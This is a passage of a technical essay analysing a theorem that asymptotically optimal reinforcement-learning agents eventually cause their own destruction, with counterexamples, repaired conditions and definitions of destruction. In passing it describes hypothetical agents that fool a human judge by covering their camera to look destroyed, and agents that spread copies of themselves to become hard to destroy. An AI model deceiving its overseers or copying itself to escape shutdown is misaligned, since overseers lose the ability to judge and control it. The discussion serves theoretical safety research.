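At nearly every step, then, the agent is free to choose, and action 0 almost certainly gives a reward of 0.9 while action 1 almost certainly gives 0. The same is true of the next several steps if the agent keeps taking action 0, and rewards after that hardly count because the discount factor is 0.1. Always taking action 0 is therefore worth about 0.9. A plan that begins with action 1 gets no reward on its first step and at most 1 on every later step, so it is worth at most about 0.1, even if two 1s in a row lead to heaven. The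 best attainable value is thus about 0.9, and so is the agent's own, because it nearly always takes action 0.

The gap can still be large just after action 1 or near a rare step at which $b_t$ is high, but the fraction of such steps goes to 0. The average gap also goes to 0, so the agent is weakly optimal but never causes the event, and the theorem is false as stated.

In the rival world where two 1s in a row lead to heaven, the best attainable value after each single 1 is 1, but the agent's value is about 0.9. This gap appears about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Including what the agent loses by taking action 1 at all, the average gap over those million steps is about 0.002, and it keeps falling, so the agent can still be optimal on average. A strongly optimal agent couldn't behave like this, because the gap of 0.1 would keep coming back.

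This agent was contrived for one world, and the three known agents explore differently. Thompson sampling follows a sampled world's best policy for a whole horizon, so if it takes action 1 because that action earns reward in the sampled world, it will often take it again on the next step. BayesExp has a reason to take action 1 twice in a row as long as it could learn something from the result. The counterexample refutes a claim about every agent with the weak guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that these three are safe.

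### Which plans the weak guarantee still forces

The theorem can be repaired for plans that are short enough compared with how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma$ and the agent's value in the true world is at most $v$ in the long run. Then a weakly optimal agent has to carry out an $m$-step plan infinitely often from any decidable context that occurs regularly, provided that the plan is computable and

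$$\gamma^{m-1} > v .$$

Suppose the agent completes the plan only $n$ times, and take the rival world in which one more completion leads to heaven. Starting the plan there is worth at least $\gamma^{m-1}$, even if the first $m-1$ steps give no reward. But the agent never completes the plan again, so its value in the rival world is also at most $v$ in the long run, by the same argument as for strongly optimal agents. The gap is then at least about $\gamma^{m-1}-v$ each time the context occurs, and the context occurs regularly, so the average gap can't go to 0.

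This argument treats the plan as a whole, so it doesn't need the faulty induction. For $m=1$ the condition is $v<1$, which follows from No Heaven. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $v = 0.9$, the condition holds for plans of up to 11 steps. In the counterexample, it fails for two-step plans because 0.1 is less than 0.9.

On the machine with the covered button, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $v$ is at most 0.5, so the condition holds for plans of up to seven steps. Lifting the cover and pressing the button takes two steps, so a weakly optimal agent has to keep pressing until the machine breaks, just as a strongly optimal one does. The 20-step walk to a distant button isn't worth starting even if heaven is certain at the end, so this argument doesn't show that a weakly optimal agent must make the walk.

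The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a long plan may contain a short one that meets it. For example, driving across town and then over a cliff may take a delivery robot 20,000 steps. But if the robot's normal route regularly takes it along the cliff's edge, it is regularly one step from going over, and the weak guarantee forces it to take that step.

The gap in the proof also disappears for agents whose horizon grows without limit in a steady enough way. For general discount weights, $\Gamma_{t+m-1}/\Gamma_t$ replaces $\gamma^{m-1}$. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, this ratio approaches 1 for every fixed $m$. Reaching heaven after a 20-step walk is worth about 0.40 at step 100 and about 0.91 at step 10,000. Since No Heaven keeps the agent's value below 1 in the long run, a plan of any fixed length eventually becomes worth starting in the rival world. A weakly optimal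 agent with such a horizon therefore has to try plans of every length from contexts that occur regularly, as Cohen and colleagues claimed. The only agents that can avoid this are those whose horizon does not keep growing, including any with a fixed discount factor.

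## What counts as destroyed, and how long "eventually" is

Under the theorem, the agent's destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible, and Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that this word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They are thinking of agents like a person or an autopilot, which normally have many means of self-destruction and would have to lose a great deal of capacity to have none. They point out that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen can give someone the means. An autopilot would probably have to lose its ability to steer the plane before it became unable to crash it.

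### Inaccessible but not incapacitated

The formal definition of inaccessibility is based only on recurring opportunities with a fixed chance of destruction within a fixed number of steps, not on capacity. Such opportunities can disappear without any real loss to the agent.

The world may become safer. If an engineer disconnects the button, the agent loses only the ability to break the machine. It can still lift the cover and press the button. Or the engineer might add another cover after every shift. The agent could still reach the button at any time, but the number of steps needed would grow beyond any fixed limit. If the agent at some point stopped opening all the covers, its destruction would count as inaccessible.

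The danger of each try may also shrink. Suppose the machine becomes sturdier with age, so that a press at step $t$ breaks it with probability $1/t^2$. Suppose also that pressing takes one step and that the agent presses at every step from step 2 onwards. The chance that the machine is still running after step $n$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\prod_{t=2}^{n}\frac{(t-1)(t+1)}{t^2}=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

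which approaches 1/2. So the agent tries the dangerous action at every step and still has an even chance of surviving forever. Most of the risk comes early. If the machine is still running just before step 100, the chance that it will ever break is only 1 per cent. An agent that presses less often has at least as good a chance.

The theorem holds here because destruction becomes inaccessible. After step 10, each press has less than a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine, and after step 1,000, less than a one-in-a-million chance. But the surviving agent can still do everything it could do before and keeps pressing the button, so it would be wrong to call it incapacitated.

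"Inaccessible" does not mean "safe" either. If a press at step $t$ breaks the machine with probability $1/t$ instead, the chance of surviving to the end of step $n$ is $1/n$, or one in a million after a million steps. The chance that a single press breaks the machine still falls below every fixed positive level, so destruction is inaccessible by the formal definition, yet an agent that presses at every step almost surely breaks the machine. This differs from the $1/t^2$ case because the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, while the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite.

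An agent that has survived so far may also mistake luck for safety. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0, whatever the true risk. They compared a risky world with a safe version of it, in which the agent never dies and the probabilities of everything else are scaled up to sum to 1. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it shifts its belief towards the safe version. Only its own death would be evidence against that version, and AIXI can't learn from it once dead.

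The original button has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the machine on each press, so only about one agent in 100 survives 90 presses. For an agent that does survive, the odds shift by about 100 to 1 in favour of the button being harmless. Martin and colleagues add that AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal, because if it always stays away from a cliff, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it jumped.

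### Which histories count as destruction

Cohen and colleagues don't commit to a definition of destruction because their theorem covers every event. They suggest that it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions.

The suggestion about rewards doesn't work with the paper's own definition of access, which requires that a plan can lead to a finite history that settles the event. A history settles an event only if every infinite continuation belongs to the event, including those that would never occur in the true world.

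Suppose the machine has broken and will never give a reward again. Even after a million steps without a reward, the model still includes an infinite history in which the next reward is 1, so no finite history can settle that all future rewards are 0. Under this definition, destruction is never accessible, even if the agent can break the machine at any time. The theorem is then trivially true, because it would hold whatever the agent did.

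A small change to the definition fixes this. Let $D$ be the set of finite histories after which, in the true world, every future reward is 0 with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Define destruction as the event that the agent's history enters $D$ at some point. This event occurs as soon as the machine breaks, and nothing later can undo it. A press therefore has a 5 per cent chance of causing the event, and the theorem applies as intended. The definition refers to the true world, but neither the agent nor its designer has to know which world that is.

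If "destroyed" means that the agent's actions no longer matter, the definition also has to refer to the true world. A single history records only what followed the actions the agent took, not what would have followed other actions.

Requiring certainty may be too strict. Suppose a broken machine has a $1/t^2$ chance of restarting by itself at each step $t$. If it is broken just before step 100, it has a 99 per cent chance of never running again. This chance rises the longer it stays broken but never reaches 100 per cent. One could count the agent as destroyed once the chance of any further reward is at most 1 per cent. But a best attainable value below 0.01 should not be enough to count it as destroyed, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a breakdown that takes 38 steps to repair would meet that condition.

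The other workable definition, from Cohen and colleagues as mentioned earlier, has a person judge from the history whether the agent has been destroyed. The event has occurred as soon as one history would convince the person. But the person can be wrong. If the agent could look destroyed by covering its camera and doing nothing for 1,000 steps, a strongly optimal agent would have to try that plan too, as long as the opportunity kept recurring. The event would then have occurred even though the machine was fine.

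Such a false alarm doesn't protect the machine, because the theorem applies to each event separately. Even if the agent has already fooled the person, its history must still eventually enter $D$ unless $D$ becomes inaccessible. A designer unsure which definition is best can therefore apply the theorem to several.

### An agent with a copy

Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent permanently loses reward but may not be destroyed. The agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine and carry on its work after the original stops receiving observations and rewards. They point out that, under some theories of personal identity, the agent has not been destroyed.

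In their model, the agent is a policy that acts on a single history. If this is the original's history, it enters $D$ when the original's machine breaks, whatever the copy is doing. The original receives no observations after the breakdown, so its history contains no evidence of what happens to the copy later. A person reading the history might still decide that the agent had survived, because it shows the agent making a copy. If destruction means that every copy has stopped working, the history has to include observations of all of them.

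Copies can also make destruction inaccessible. Suppose each copy runs its own machine, and each button press has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking that copy's machine. If five copies press their buttons once, the chance of losing all five is about one in 3.2 million. If the number of copies keeps growing, the chance of losing them all within any fixed number of steps goes to 0. The agent would then count as incapacitated because it had become so hard to destroy. But the number might not keep growing, because an agent that tries everything may also try shutting down its copies.

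### The agent keeps acting after its destruction

In Cohen and colleagues' model, every history is infinite. When the machine breaks, the agent goes on choosing actions and receiving a reward of 0, so "destroyed" describes the kind of history it has and doesn't end the process. The lemma about trying everything still applies. Because the lamp stays off forever, the context "the lamp is off" keeps recurring, and a strongly optimal agent has to keep trying every computable plan in it, since one of those plans might make the machine work again and lead to heaven.

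Martin and colleagues also consider a more literal model of death, in which the environment stops sending observations and rewards. The agent then can't act again, because its policy needs them to choose the next action. They prove that replacing this abrupt end with a permanent state of reward 0 leaves the value of every policy unchanged. If that state produces an observation that never occurs anywhere else, a finite history is also enough to tell whether the agent has died.

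The equivalence depends on how the rewards are scaled. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its world and receives only negative rewards will take an action that leads to certain death if one is available. For example, suppose we subtract 1 from every reward the machine gives, and pressing the button ends the interaction at once. Working forever is then worth −0.5, while lifting the cover and pressing the button is worth −0.1.

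If we add 1 to all these rewards to return to the usual scale, the state after death gives a reward of 1 forever, which makes it a heaven. A true world in which the agent might die this way violates the No Heaven assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though the agent has every reason to seek death there.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the end of a program's predictions should count as the agent's death. AIXI's beliefs include programs that predict the history only up to some point and then output nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing output as ignorance about what comes next as it is to interpret it as a prediction that the agent will die. They know of no strong argument that missing output tends to coincide with a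 chance of death.

They give an example in which the choice matters. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky one gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end means death. If the end means only that the agent doesn't know what follows, it might assume the lowest possible reward at every later step. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so it would assume 1, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3.

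The theorem about destruction doesn't depend on this choice. In Cohen and colleagues' environments, the probabilities of the next observation and reward always add up to 1, so the interaction never ends.

### The theorem sets no date

Suppose that each press of a button has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the machine, and that from step 2 onwards the agent presses at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, the example schedule in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. The machine's chance of surviving the first $T$ steps is

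$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{t}\right)\approx 1.04\,T^{-0.1}.$$

The chance of survival goes to 0, so the machine breaks with probability 1, but the chance falls very slowly. It is about 52 per cent after 1,000 steps and 26 per cent after a million, and it reaches about 1 per cent only after $10^{20}$ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take about three million years.

Each time the chance of survival halves, the next halving takes 1,024 times as long. A machine that is still running at a late step $t$ has about a 7 per cent chance of breaking before step $2t$, however large $t$ is. These doublings never end, so the machine can't survive forever. Yet its average lifetime is infinite, because the few machines that survive early on last so long.

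The early steps matter most for a machine with a limited working life. Nearly half of these machines break within the first 1,000 steps, and only about another quarter break in the next 999,000. So "eventually" may mean very soon, as it did for the agents that fell into traps in Cohen and colleagues' gridworld.

A strongly optimal agent can last arbitrarily long, though the schedule in this example doesn't show this because it isn't good enough for every computable world. An agent could work for its first $N$ steps without touching the button and then start Inq afresh. With a fixed discount factor, Inq's guarantee applies from that point on, as it did in the counterexample for weakly optimal agents, so this agent is strongly optimal whether $N$ is a thousand or $10^{100}$. During those first $N$ steps, it has no chance of breaking the machine by pressing the button.

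The guarantee's benefits can take just as long to arrive. During its first $N$ steps, the delayed agent learns nothing about how to do better and may miss most of the attainable reward. Aslanides points out that in general we can't judge an agent after a fixed time, because the time it needs to learn depends on the environment. Leike and colleagues give no rate at which their Thompson sampling agent approaches the optimum. They would prefer finite-time guarantees but think these are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

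They also see a conflict between discounting, which gives priority to the present, and a standard that applies only in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, but an agent can do badly over any given 44 steps and still be strongly optimal.
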